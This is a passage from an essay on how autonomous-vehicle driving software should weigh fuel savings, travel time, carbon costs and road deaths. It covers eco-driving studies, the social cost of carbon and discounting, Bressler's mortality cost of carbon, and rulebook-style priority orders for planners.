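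In *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*, Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020) drove a petrol Mazda CX-7 and an electric Nissan Leaf around a track in simulated traffic of 74 vehicles. Their controller predicted what the car in front would do and planned the test car's speed to avoid needless acceleration and braking. They compared it with a standard computer model of a human driver.

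| | Human-driver model | Controller predicting alone | Controller receiving the plans of the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda, fuel | 2.556 litres | 2.241 litres (12% less) | 1.978 litres (23% less) |
| Mazda, travel time | 24 min 1 s | 24 min 0 s | 23 min 34 s |
| Leaf, electricity | 4.090 kWh | 3.766 kWh (8% less) | 3.247 kWh (21% less) |
| Leaf, travel time | 23 min 49 s | 23 min 40 s | 23 min 36 s |

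The savings added no travel time, and on average the cars didn't leave longer gaps, measured in seconds. The larger savings depend on other cars broadcasting their plans, which few cars on the road can do. Ard and colleagues also report savings of over 30 per cent in some runs, but in those runs the controller could read the scripted movements of the car in front ahead of time, so they treat those results as an upper bound.

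They also tested a simpler controller that stayed well back from the car in front. It cut the Mazda's fuel use by 15 per cent, more than the controller that predicted alone. But it raised the average gap from 3.5 seconds to 5.7, and they estimated that the traffic behind burned 0.9 per cent more fuel than it did behind the human-driver model. When the best controller was used in a string of six automated cars, the traffic behind burned 4.5 per cent less. A team that measures only its own car would miss both effects, and might choose a setting that saves fuel in that car but makes other vehicles burn more.

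*Energy-Efficient Lane Changes Planning and Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Joa, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a plug-in hybrid that saved both time and energy. The car received the timing of upcoming traffic lights and changed lanes to catch green ones. In a typical run over a 4 km route, it stopped 5 times, compared with 13 for a version that stayed in its lane and did not consider energy use. The average trip time fell from 13 minutes 53 seconds to 12 minutes 3 seconds.

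The reported energy saving of 37.1 per cent is too high. The car's average rose from 29.04 to 39.81 miles per gallon equivalent, a unit that puts petrol and electricity on one scale. It went 37.1 per cent further on the same energy, so it used 27 per cent less energy over the same distance.

*Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same error. With the software, an electric Hyundai IONIQ 5 used an average of 580 watt-hours for motion over a test run, compared with 808 for a human driver in the same car. That is a saving of 28 per cent, but the paper reports it as 39 per cent, which is how much more the human used. Total energy use, including equipment, was 24 per cent lower with the software.

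The human took 522 seconds on average and the software took 823, about five minutes longer, because its cost function set no minimum speed or limit on travel time. The slower drive saved 228 watt-hours of motion energy. On the grid assumed earlier, that is about 20 grams of carbon dioxide per minute of delay, compared with about 240 grams per minute for the electric car on the motorway. The same delay would therefore save roughly twelve times as much carbon dioxide on the motorway.

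Kim and colleagues also tested an energy-saving controller that never changed lanes. It was the slowest of all, at 1,047 seconds. Its motion energy was within 2 per cent of the lane-changing version's, but it used more energy overall because the car's equipment ran for longer, as the formula predicts. The lane-changing version took 301 seconds longer than the human. In that extra time, a driving computer drawing an additional 1 kW would have used 84 watt-hours, more than a third of the motion energy that version saved.

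Track tests cover few routes. *Powertrain Hybridization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nazari, Gowans and Abtahi, 2023) used a wider range, drawn from 270 real urban trips by five drivers. It computed how a car could have followed the same traffic more smoothly without leaving room for others to cut in. In simulation, the smoother driving cut a petrol car's fuel use by 11 to 17 per cent, depending on the driver. Hybrids saved between 5 and 22 per cent. Those with large motors, which already recover much of their braking energy, saved the least. The calculation assumed that the movements of the traffic ahead were known in advance, so a real car would probably save less.

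The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021) lists better fuel efficiency as a benefit to drivers and passengers, and lower emissions per mile as a benefit to society. When smoother driving doesn't lengthen the trip, both groups benefit, so the team should adopt those settings first, after checking how they affect safety and the traffic behind. On the motorway trip, however, saving fuel makes the journey longer for the occupants.

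### From one car to a fleet

Vindula Jayawardana, Cathy Wu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how smooth driving at traffic lights would affect carbon emissions across whole cities. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-Driving at Scale* (2025), they simulated a million traffic scenarios at 6,011 signalised intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Software trained by trial and error adjusted the speeds of cars approaching the lights.

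When every car in the simulation took part, carbon dioxide emissions at the intersections fell by 11 to 22 per cent, with no loss of traffic flow or safety. When only 10 per cent of cars took part, the reduction was still between a quarter and a half as large, because a car that approaches a light smoothly makes the cars behind it drive more smoothly too. About 70 per cent of the benefit came from 20 per cent of the intersections.

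Those percentages apply only to emissions around the intersections. If driving near traffic lights produced a third of a city's road emissions, the city's total road emissions would fall by between 4 and 7 per cent.

The computers that drive autonomous vehicles, by contrast, increase emissions. In *Data Centers on Wheels* (2023), Soumya Sudhakar, Vivienne Sze and Sertac Karaman, also at MIT, calculated that the computers in a billion autonomous vehicles, each drawing 840 watts for an hour a day, would cause about as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did at the time. They would use roughly 307 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. In over 90 per cent of the scenarios modelled, each computer would have to draw less than 1,200 watts to keep emissions below that level.

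The computer's energy use per kilometre depends on the car's speed. At 110 km/h, an 840-watt computer adds less than 8 watt-hours per kilometre, which is minor. At 30 km/h, it adds 28 watt-hours per kilometre, about a third of what the car in the earlier table uses with ordinary equipment. In slow traffic, the computer could easily use more electricity than the gentle driving it makes possible would save.

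Engineers can cut the computer's power use with more efficient chips or smaller neural networks. But some of the computing may improve safety, since a larger network might spot a pedestrian sooner. If so, the computer's power budget is also a value-laden setting, which a team looking only at speeds and following distances would miss.

### When extra travel cancels the saving

Mersky mentions that automation could raise fuel use indirectly by making people more tolerant of long commutes. People may also take trips they would otherwise have skipped, or send the car somewhere with no one in it.

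In *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019), Taiebat, Stolper and Xu used US travel-survey data to estimate how the distance people drive responds to the cost of travel, including both fuel and the value of their time. Their central estimate is an elasticity of −0.4, meaning that a 10 per cent fall in the combined cost raises distance travelled by about 4 per cent. Households responded more strongly to the cost of time than to the cost of fuel, and wealthier households responded more strongly overall.

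One forecast is that an average household with a private autonomous car would travel 2 to 47 per cent more. The range is wide because nobody knows how much less people will mind time in a car when they don't have to drive. Near the upper end, total energy use could rise even though the car uses less energy per kilometre.

If gentler driving cuts emissions per kilometre by a fraction *s*, extra travel cancels the saving once total distance grows by a fraction of *s* / (1 − *s*).

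| Saving per kilometre | Extra travel that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 28% | 39% |

The last row contains the two figures from Kim and colleagues' test. Their 39 per cent is how much further the car could travel on the motion energy the human driver used, so it is wrong to call it an energy saving.

A 47 per cent rise in travel would cancel any saving per kilometre of less than 32 per cent, which includes nearly all the savings in this section. A 2 per cent rise would barely reduce them. If the elasticity is −0.4 at every level of cost, a 10 per cent saving disappears once the combined cost of travel falls by about 23 per cent. The cost could quite easily fall that far. For example, if time made up 80 per cent of it and passengers minded that time 30 per cent less, it would fall by 24 per cent.

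How much of this extra travel a decision-maker should count depends on the decision. A government considering whether to encourage private autonomous cars should count all of it, because the alternative is fewer of those cars. An engineer choosing between 110 and 130 km/h should count only the difference in travel between the two settings. People will commute further in a self-driving car at either speed, so most of the extra travel would happen under both settings. It would therefore be a mistake to reject the slower setting because automation will increase traffic anyway.

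If anything, the extra travel strengthens the case for the slower setting, because a given saving per kilometre avoids more carbon when the fleet covers more kilometres. Longer journey times also discourage some travel, though less than they would if the occupants had to drive. If people travel more because they can read or sleep on the way, the eight minutes lost on the motorway also matter less to them than they would to a human driver.

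## Putting a value on future climate harm

On the 100 km motorway trip, driving at 110 km/h instead of 130 cuts the petrol car's carbon dioxide emissions by 3.2 kg and adds 8.4 minutes to the journey. To compare the two, a design team needs a common unit. Economists usually convert the emissions into money using the social cost of carbon, the estimated value of the worldwide harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does over time. Published figures range from less than $5 to more than $1,000 a tonne, and ethical choices account for much of that range.

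### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out a full calculation in four steps.

1. Project population, income and emissions up to the year 2300. Nobody can predict these, so EPA runs the whole calculation thousands of times with different projections.
2. Add some extra carbon dioxide in one year and use a climate model to work out how much warmer each later year becomes.
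3. Estimate the harm from that extra warming in each year, in money. EPA averages three sets of estimates. Two build up the total from separate harms such as deaths, lost crops and coastal flooding, and the other summarises earlier studies statistically.
4. Discount each year's harm back to the year of the emission, and add up the results.

In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance." EPA had largely followed the advice of a National Academies committee that she had co-chaired.

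In the third step, EPA leaves out most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and the possibility that warming passes a tipping point. EPA therefore thinks its figures are probably too low.

The fourth step, discounting, can change the answer more than any of this. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide did $5 of harm every year for 200 years, or $1,000 in all. Its social cost would be about $430 at a discount rate of 1 per cent, $245 at 2 per cent and $100 at 5 per cent.

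### The Ramsey rule

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future harms and benefits count for less than present ones. Because it compounds, a difference of a few percentage points greatly changes the present value of harm a century away. The table shows what $1,000 of future harm is worth today.

| Discount rate | Harm in 50 years | Harm in 100 years | Harm in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
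| 1% | $608 | $370 | $137 |
| 2% | $372 | $138 | $19 |
| 5% | $87 | $7.60 | 6 cents |

Economists usually explain the rate with a formula that goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

**r = ρ + ηg**

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. *ρ* (rho) is pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less just because it comes later. *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and one can also read it as aversion to inequality. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and 37 per cent as much if *η* is 1.42.

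There are two separate reasons for discounting. EPA's central case has a *ρ* of 0.2 per cent and an *η* of 1.24, which give a rate of 2 per cent if consumption grows by about 1.45 per cent a year. At that growth rate, people a century from now will be just over four times as rich, and for that reason alone $1,000 of harm to them counts as about $168. Pure time preference, which discounts harm only because it comes later, reduces that to about $138. Nearly all the discounting in this case therefore reflects the expected wealth of future people.

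EPA based these numbers on the inflation-adjusted return on ten-year US government bonds. That return averaged between 1.55 and 1.98 per cent from 1991 to 2020, depending on how one measures expected inflation, and was higher over a longer period. EPA chose starting rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent, then looked for values of *ρ* and *η* that would reproduce them. The 0.2 per cent annual discount on future people's welfare came from this fitting, not from an ethical judgement about how much their welfare should count.

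| Starting rate | ρ | η | Tonne emitted in 2020 | In 2025 | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 | $130 | $140 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $190 | $210 | $230 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 | $360 | $380 |

The values are in 2020 dollars, and those for 2025 come from the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. Lowering the starting discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the result, whereas switching between EPA's three sets of damage estimates changes the 2020 value by less than 20 per cent.

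Uncertainty about growth also lowers the discount rate over time. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Then $1,000 of harm in 100 years is worth either $370 or $7.60 today, and the average is $189. That average corresponds to a single rate of about 1.7 per cent, rather than the midpoint of 3 per cent, because almost all of it comes from the low-rate case. EPA's method has the same effect. In some of its runs the economy shrinks and the discount rate becomes negative, so harm to people in that poorer future counts for more than the same harm today.

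### How governments changed the number

The social cost of carbon became a regular part of US rule-making because of a dispute about cars. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent a fuel-economy rule back to the Department of Transportation, which had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide. The court accepted that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero".

The figure has since changed with each administration. The Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics*, a syndicated New York Times report, gives it as $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden. The fall to less than $5 came from changing two settings rather than from new climate science. According to EPA, the first Trump administration kept the same models but tried to count only the damage inside the United States, and discounted future harm at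 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, $1,000 of harm a century away is valued at $1.15 today.

In May 2025, the second Trump administration told federal agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the instruction in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He argues that the uncertainties are too great, and that weighing such doubtful figures against more concrete costs would mislead the public. The uncertainties he lists include the choice of discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

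Few climate scientists share the doubt about human influence, but the estimates are uncertain. Still, leaving the harm out values it at zero, which is lower than nearly any estimate. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped bring the measure into US policy, told the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) records that some members of Congress had questioned whether the method followed federal guidance, while others had thought the estimates were out of date and too low.

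The US government is also withdrawing the rules that relied on such figures. In February 2026 EPA reversed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, according to Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*. Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026) reports that the agency repealed carbon limits for power plants in September. *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher, 2026) describes the administration's announcement in late October that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had written its 2023 report to support that methane rule.

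Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recommends two values for a tonne emitted in 2026, and its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026) labels each by its ethical assumption. The value is €350 with a pure time preference of 1 per cent, which gives the present generation's welfare more weight, and €1,000 with a pure time preference of zero, which gives all generations equal weight. Both come from an adapted version of GIVE, one of the models behind EPA's damage estimates, according to the agency's *greenhouse gas emissions*. The figures for 2024 were €300 and €880, according to its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2024). The agency advises analysts who use one value to test their result with the other.

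Some governments avoid estimating damage. Britain, for example, bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets. These values help find the cheapest way to meet a target, but they don't measure the harm done by a tonne of emissions, so they can't be used to judge whether the target is right.

None of this binds a carmaker. Clark's memo applies to federal agencies, and a company in California could use the old EPA figures, the German ones or its own.

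### The carbon price at which slowing down pays

The break-even carbon price is the value of a tonne at which the two speeds are equally good:

**carbon price = (value of time lost − value of fuel saved) / tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided**

Before rounding, the petrol car's slower trip takes 0.14 hours longer, saves 1.38 litres of fuel and avoids 0.00318 tonnes of CO2. Suppose there is one person in the car, whose time is worth $20 an hour, and petrol costs $0.90 a litre. The lost time is worth $2.80 and the saved fuel $1.24, so the slower trip breaks even if the avoided emissions are worth $1.56, or about $490 a tonne. If the car saved 1.5 litres instead, the break-even price would fall to about $420, so a small error in the fuel estimate matters.

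The value of time matters more. The US Department of Transportation values travel time as a percentage of hourly income. The current federal figures are $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities, according to a comparison by Caltrans (2026), California's transport department. A 100 km motorway trip is closer to travel between cities.

| Case | Time lost | Fuel or power saved | Break-even price per tonne |
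|---|---|---|---|
| One person, $20 an hour | $2.80 | $1.24 | $490 |
| One person, $21.80 an hour | $3.05 | $1.24 | $570 |
| One person, $28.20 an hour | $3.94 | $1.24 | $850 |
| One person, $14 an hour | $1.96 | $1.24 | $225 |
| Two people, $20 an hour each | $5.59 | $1.24 | $1,370 |
| Electric car, one person, $20 an hour | $2.80 | $0.85 | $970 |

The electric car's figure assumes 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and the same grid as before. The $14 case uses the earlier example of a passenger who minds travel time 30 per cent less in a self-driving car, which cuts the break-even price by more than half. If the passenger's time is valued at less than about $8.90 an hour, the fuel saving alone pays for the delay. For an empty robotaxi, only the hourly value of the car has to be below $8.90.

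Pump prices include tax, which a state could raise instead of writing a speed rule. A government adding up costs for society as a whole would leave the tax out of the fuel saving, because the treasury loses whatever tax the driver saves. Leaving it out raises the break-even price slightly in the United States and considerably in Europe, where tax makes up much more of the pump price.

These results can be compared with the published values. Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, and the conversion below assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

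| Estimate for a tonne | Roughly, in 2026 dollars | Slow down at $20 an hour? | At $28.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2.5% | $160 | No | No |
| EPA, 2.0% | $260 | No | No |
| EPA, 1.5% | $450 | No | No |
| Germany, 1% pure time preference | $400 | No | No |
| Germany, zero pure time preference | $1,150 | Yes | Yes |

The two German values differ only in whether future people's welfare counts equally, but they lead to opposite decisions. The higher value would also justify slowing down the electric car with one person in it, though not the petrol car with two. For the passenger whose time is worth $14 an hour, EPA's central value is already high enough to justify slowing down.

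Some academic estimates are higher still, for reasons unrelated to discounting. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig studied how national economies responded when the whole planet was unusually warm, and found much larger losses than from warm years in a single country. Their 2024 working paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, puts the social cost of carbon above $1,000. If that figure is right, the car should slow down even at $28.20 an hour. But Bilal and Känzig infer the effects of lasting warming from short-lived changes in temperature, and few officials have adopted a figure that high.

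The calculation also leaves out crashes. Road-safety researchers often assume that deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, which would make the risk at 110 km/h about half that at 130. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. If motorways have half that rate, slowing down would prevent about 1.8 deaths in 10 million such trips by human drivers. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so the safety benefit is worth about $2.40 a trip. Together with the fuel savings, that covers the delay, valued at $20 an hour, even without a carbon price. If an autonomous car had a tenth of a human driver's risk, the safety benefit would be 24 cents a trip and would lower the break-even carbon price by only about $75, so the choice of speed would depend more on climate harm.

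### Counting deaths instead of dollars

R. Daniel Bressler, an economist at Columbia University, proposed a measure that needs neither a discount rate nor a price on life. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates how many people one more tonne of carbon dioxide kills through temperature changes between 2020 and 2100. Bressler combined published studies of heat and cold deaths into a curve relating death rates to warming, and added it to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy.

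In his main scenario the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100, and a million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 226 deaths. If the world instead cuts its emissions to zero by 2050 and warming stops at 2.4 °C, the same million tonnes cause 107.

| | World warms by 4.1 °C | World warms by 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million tonnes | 226 | 107 |
| Deaths from driving 10 million of these trips at 130 instead of 110 km/h | 7.2 | 3.4 |
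| Deaths per year for a million cars, each driving 10,000 km on motorways | 72 | 34 |

At the US average rate, crashes kill about 7.5 people per 10 million trips of 100 km. In the hotter scenario, the extra emissions from choosing the faster speed kill about as many people, and in the cooler scenario they kill about half as many. The trip's total carbon dioxide emissions at 130 km/h would kill about 40 people per 10 million trips in the hotter scenario.

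The faster trip saves one person 8.4 minutes. In the hotter scenario, others lose more life than that in total if each death takes away more than 22 years. In the cooler scenario the break-even point is 47 years per death, which is implausible if most victims are old, as they usually are in heatwaves. A minute of delay is also a smaller loss than a minute of life, because the passenger is still alive during it, but a second passenger would double the time saved.

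The choice of scenario matters so much because each further degree of warming causes more deaths than the last. In Bressler's model, a million extra tonnes cause five deaths in the late 2040s, when the world is 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and 40 in the last five years of the century, when it is 4 °C warmer. His hotter scenario now looks too pessimistic as a forecast, since the UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment put warming under current policies at about 2.8 °C. A straight line between his results for the two scenarios gives roughly 135 deaths per million tonnes at that level, or 4.3 per 10 million trips, which is still more than half of the average crash toll.

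The estimate of deaths at any given temperature is less certain. Bressler's low estimate for the hotter scenario is that a million tonnes of emissions would prevent 171 deaths, because milder winters would save more people than hotter summers would kill. The high estimate is that they would cause 678 deaths. The measure also leaves out deaths from floods, hunger and war, and all deaths after 2100. *Estimates of Country Level Temperature-Related Mortality Damage* (Bressler, Moore and colleagues, 2021) later estimated the relationship between temperature and deaths for each country, which helps to show where the deaths would occur.

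A tonne of emissions does more harm if other people do less to limit climate change. A team that sets a vehicle's cruising speed is therefore also making a guess about other people's climate policy.

### Should future people's welfare count for less?

Ramsey himself thought that pure time preference was "ethically indefensible". A person born in 2090 will feel heat and grief as much as someone alive now, and her date of birth seems no better a reason to discount her welfare than her place of birth. At a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, the welfare of someone living 100 years from now counts 37 per cent as much as ours.

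One uncontroversial reason for a small positive discount rate is that future people may never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year in his 2006 review for the British government to reflect the chance of human extinction. Over a century, that rate discounts welfare by about 10 per cent, far less than the German rate of 1 per cent.

The main argument for a higher discount rate is that analysts should not replace the public's preferences with their own. People show how they weigh the present against the future when they save, borrow and invest, and on this view a government should use the same rate. EPA generally takes this approach, although it lists several problems with it. People who borrow on credit cards at high rates may be poor or badly informed rather than indifferent to the future. No market sells safe investments that mature in 200 years. Most importantly, interest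 rates reflect how people trade their own present consumption against their own future consumption, which is a poor guide to how much harm they should be allowed to do to others.

Another defence of discounting relies on compensation. At 2 per cent interest, $138 invested today grows to $1,000 in a century, so instead of preventing $1,000 of harm to people living then, we could invest $138 now and give them the proceeds. That would be a good argument if somebody made the investment, but nobody does when a car drives at 130 km/h to save its passenger eight minutes.

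There could be so many future people that giving them equal weight may seem to ask too much of people today, though the sacrifice here is only eight minutes. Owe and Baum point out in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that how much effort people owe to the future is a separate question from how much future people matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit used this distinction against discounting. He said that if a sacrifice is too great, we should conclude that nobody has to make it, rather than that future people matter less.

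The growth part of the Ramsey rule is easier to defend, because losing $100 usually hurts a rich person less than a poor one. But EPA adds up the damage across the world and discounts it using the world's average growth rate, so it discounts the losses of a farmer whose country stays poor as though he had grown rich with everyone else.

The same principle applies between people alive at the same time. If a dollar matters less to a rich person in 2100 than to us, it matters more to a poor person in Bangladesh today than to an American. Counting losses this way is called equity weighting, and it usually raises the social cost of carbon. The US government's working group excluded equity-weighted estimates when it compiled its first figures in 2009, whereas Umweltbundesamt's *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (2026) includes a section on the subject. It is hard to see why concern for inequality should lower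 the value placed on harm to future people but not raise the value placed on harm to poor people.

Economists who have published on the subject don't agree on a single discount rate, but their answers are close together. EPA cites three surveys, each with a median answer of 2 per cent and a mean between 2.3 and 2.7 per cent. These rates include the effect of economic growth as well as pure time preference, so they are compatible with a pure time preference close to zero. It is harder to get a rate from the general public, because surveys find that people's time preferences are inconsistent.

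In this example, a pure time preference of 1 per cent can determine how fast the car goes. On balance, that rate needs a better defence than it usually gets. A team that adopts it should be prepared to tell the people affected that their welfare counts for less because they live later.

### Whether one trip harms anyone

The argument so far has treated 3.2 kg of carbon dioxide as a small harm, but the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denies that it is a harm at all. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. He argues that climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and that nobody will be worse off because he did. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood because of torrential rain, where the quart doesn't cause the flood. He still considers climate change a grave moral problem, but he thinks the duty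 to solve it falls mainly on governments and that individuals should press them to act.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist at Oxford, calls this view a kind of denialism. In *Against Denialism* (2019), he replies that the atmosphere is so unstable that even one drive will eventually change the weather everywhere. Over the decades, different storms will form in different places, killing some people and sparing others, and nobody can know who they will be. But the drive also adds a little warming, which makes harmful weather slightly more likely overall, so its expected harm is greater than zero.

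Broome has the stronger argument. If 10 million fast trips cause seven deaths, the trips can't all add zero to the expected number of deaths. Perhaps most trips do no harm and a very few push some process over a threshold. But a driver who can't tell which kind of trip she is making still takes about a one in 1.4 million chance of killing somebody, on Bressler's hotter scenario. People consider crash risks of that size worth thinking about.

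The expected harm doesn't by itself make the trip wrong, because it has to be weighed against the trip's benefits. Van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that driving predictably causes emissions, but that this alone doesn't show that all car use is unjustified. Broome thinks that individuals can meet their duty not to harm others by offsetting their emissions. If a company could reliably remove carbon dioxide from the air for less than $490 a tonne, it could keep the faster speed for the $20 passenger and still gain overall after paying for the removal. But many offsets don't work as promised, so the company would need to check that the removal had happened.

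A rule for a whole fleet changes the question even for someone who agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong. Whoever sets the cruising speed for a million petrol cars determines about 320,000 tonnes of emissions a year and, on Bressler's figures, between 34 and 72 deaths. The tonnage is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the world's yearly emissions, but if that made it harmless, as the river argument implies, a small country's emissions would harm nobody either. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about a person out for a Sunday drive, whereas a regulator who sets a fleet's speed is doing the kind of thing he says governments ought to do. A manufacturer that sets it has a similar power over other people's driving.

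### Whether money can measure deaths

To express deaths in dollars, an analyst has to assign a dollar value to each lost year of life. Bressler shows how much this choice matters by setting the value at different multiples of an average person's annual consumption.

| Value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption | Social cost of carbon, 4.1 °C | Social cost of carbon, 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|
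| 1 | $135 | $91 |
| 2 | $177 | $110 |
| 4 (his main case) | $258 | $158 |
| 8 | $414 | $221 |
| 16 | $789 | $430 |

In the paper's own dollars, only the $789 estimate is above the $490 break-even price. The $414 estimate might also be above that price after adjusting for inflation.

People usually defend such prices by saying that they put a value on reducing small risks, not on the lives of particular people. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. People make similar trades when they drive to a slightly cheaper shop, accepting a small risk of death to save a little money. Even if a team refuses to set a price, the speed it chooses for its vehicles implies one.

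The defence is weaker here than for crashes. A passenger who accepts some risk for a quicker trip bears part of the danger and gets all the benefit. The people killed by the emissions get none of the benefit, did not agree to the risk, and cannot be compensated afterwards. The price also depends on what people can afford, because it reflects what they would pay, so a model that uses national incomes will value a death in a poor country less than one in a rich country.

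Monetary estimates capture harm to nature even less well. The EPA defines the benefit of cutting emissions as what the people affected would pay to avoid the damage. Owe and Baum note that some species could die out with little effect on human welfare. Anyone who thinks those species matter in themselves will find the social cost of carbon too low at any discount rate.

Using both units exposes an inconsistency that dollars alone would hide. At $13 million each, with no discounting, the deaths from a tonne of carbon dioxide come to about $2,900 in Bressler's hotter scenario and $1,400 in the cooler one. Either figure is high enough to make the petrol car slow down, even with two people in it. His own main estimates, which also include other climate damage, are $258 and $158. They are lower because he discounts future deaths and bases the value of a year of life on the world's average consumption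 instead of American incomes. A US company that used $13 million for a road death and $258 for a tonne of carbon dioxide would be valuing a death from its car's emissions at less than a tenth of a death in a crash. The company may have reasons for this, but it should be aware of the difference before its engineers turn the two numbers into weights.

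## Writing weights and limits into the driving software

A team that has put prices on carbon, travel time and road deaths still has to decide how the planning software will use them. The software can add up all the costs, rule out some outcomes, or rank the goals so that a lower one counts only when the options tie on the higher ones. The same estimates can lead to different driving depending on the method.

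### Three forms for the same values

A weighted sum gives each path the score

**J = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ**

Each *c* is an amount of something unwanted, such as seconds of delay or litres of fuel, and each *w* is its weight. A hard limit has the form *c* ≤ *L*. Under a strict priority order, the software compares paths on the most important item and compares them on the second only if they tie. Engineers call this order lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way.

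Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The figures are invented.

| Candidate path | Crash risk (per billion) | Delay (seconds) | Energy (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Slow down, then pass with more room | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop until the cyclist has gone | 1.9 | 10 | 6 |

With every weight set to 1, passing at once scores 6, slowing down first scores 7 and stopping scores 17.9, so the car chooses the lowest score and passes at once. If the team adds a hard limit of 3 on crash risk, the car slows down and then passes. Under a strict order with crash risk first, the car stops. Stopping takes eight seconds longer than slowing down and uses twice the energy, and it reduces the risk from 2 in a billion to 1.9 in a billion.

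Engineers can imitate a strict order by setting the weights far apart. Here the car stops once the weight on crash risk exceeds 110. If the two safer paths differed in crash risk by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 1,100, so no fixed weight is guaranteed to work for every scene. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) is one attempt to get a strict order from a single adjustable score.

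### Rulebooks

The best-known version of the priority order for driving comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a number, where zero means full compliance and a higher number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene.

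How a violation is scored determines what the car does when it has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that is already over the limit gets no extra penalty for going faster. The paper suggests scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, it suggests scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

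A rulebook ranks a set of such rules, but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If every rule ranks above or below every other, this becomes the strict priority order. If some pairs are unranked, some outcomes can't be compared, and developers add rankings until the planner can always choose. Developers may also merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can use weights within a rank and strict priority between ranks.

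Censi and colleagues show how reordering two rules changes the path planned for a car overtaking a stationary vehicle. If lane-keeping ranks above clearance, the path stays in the lane and passes close to the vehicle. If clearance ranks first, the path crosses the lane boundary, leaving more room.

In their other, harsher example, the researchers made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was doing 9.5 metres a second. They capped braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, so stopping would take nearly 13 metres. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because that path gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Under the second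 rule, the car hits at a higher speed to avoid blame, a trade-off many people would reject if they saw it stated so plainly.

The production code at nuTonomy had about 15 rules, and the company estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. A single ranking may not suit every driving context, so *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on rulebooks, treats its priority orders only as reference baselines.

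### Duties as limits, consequences as costs

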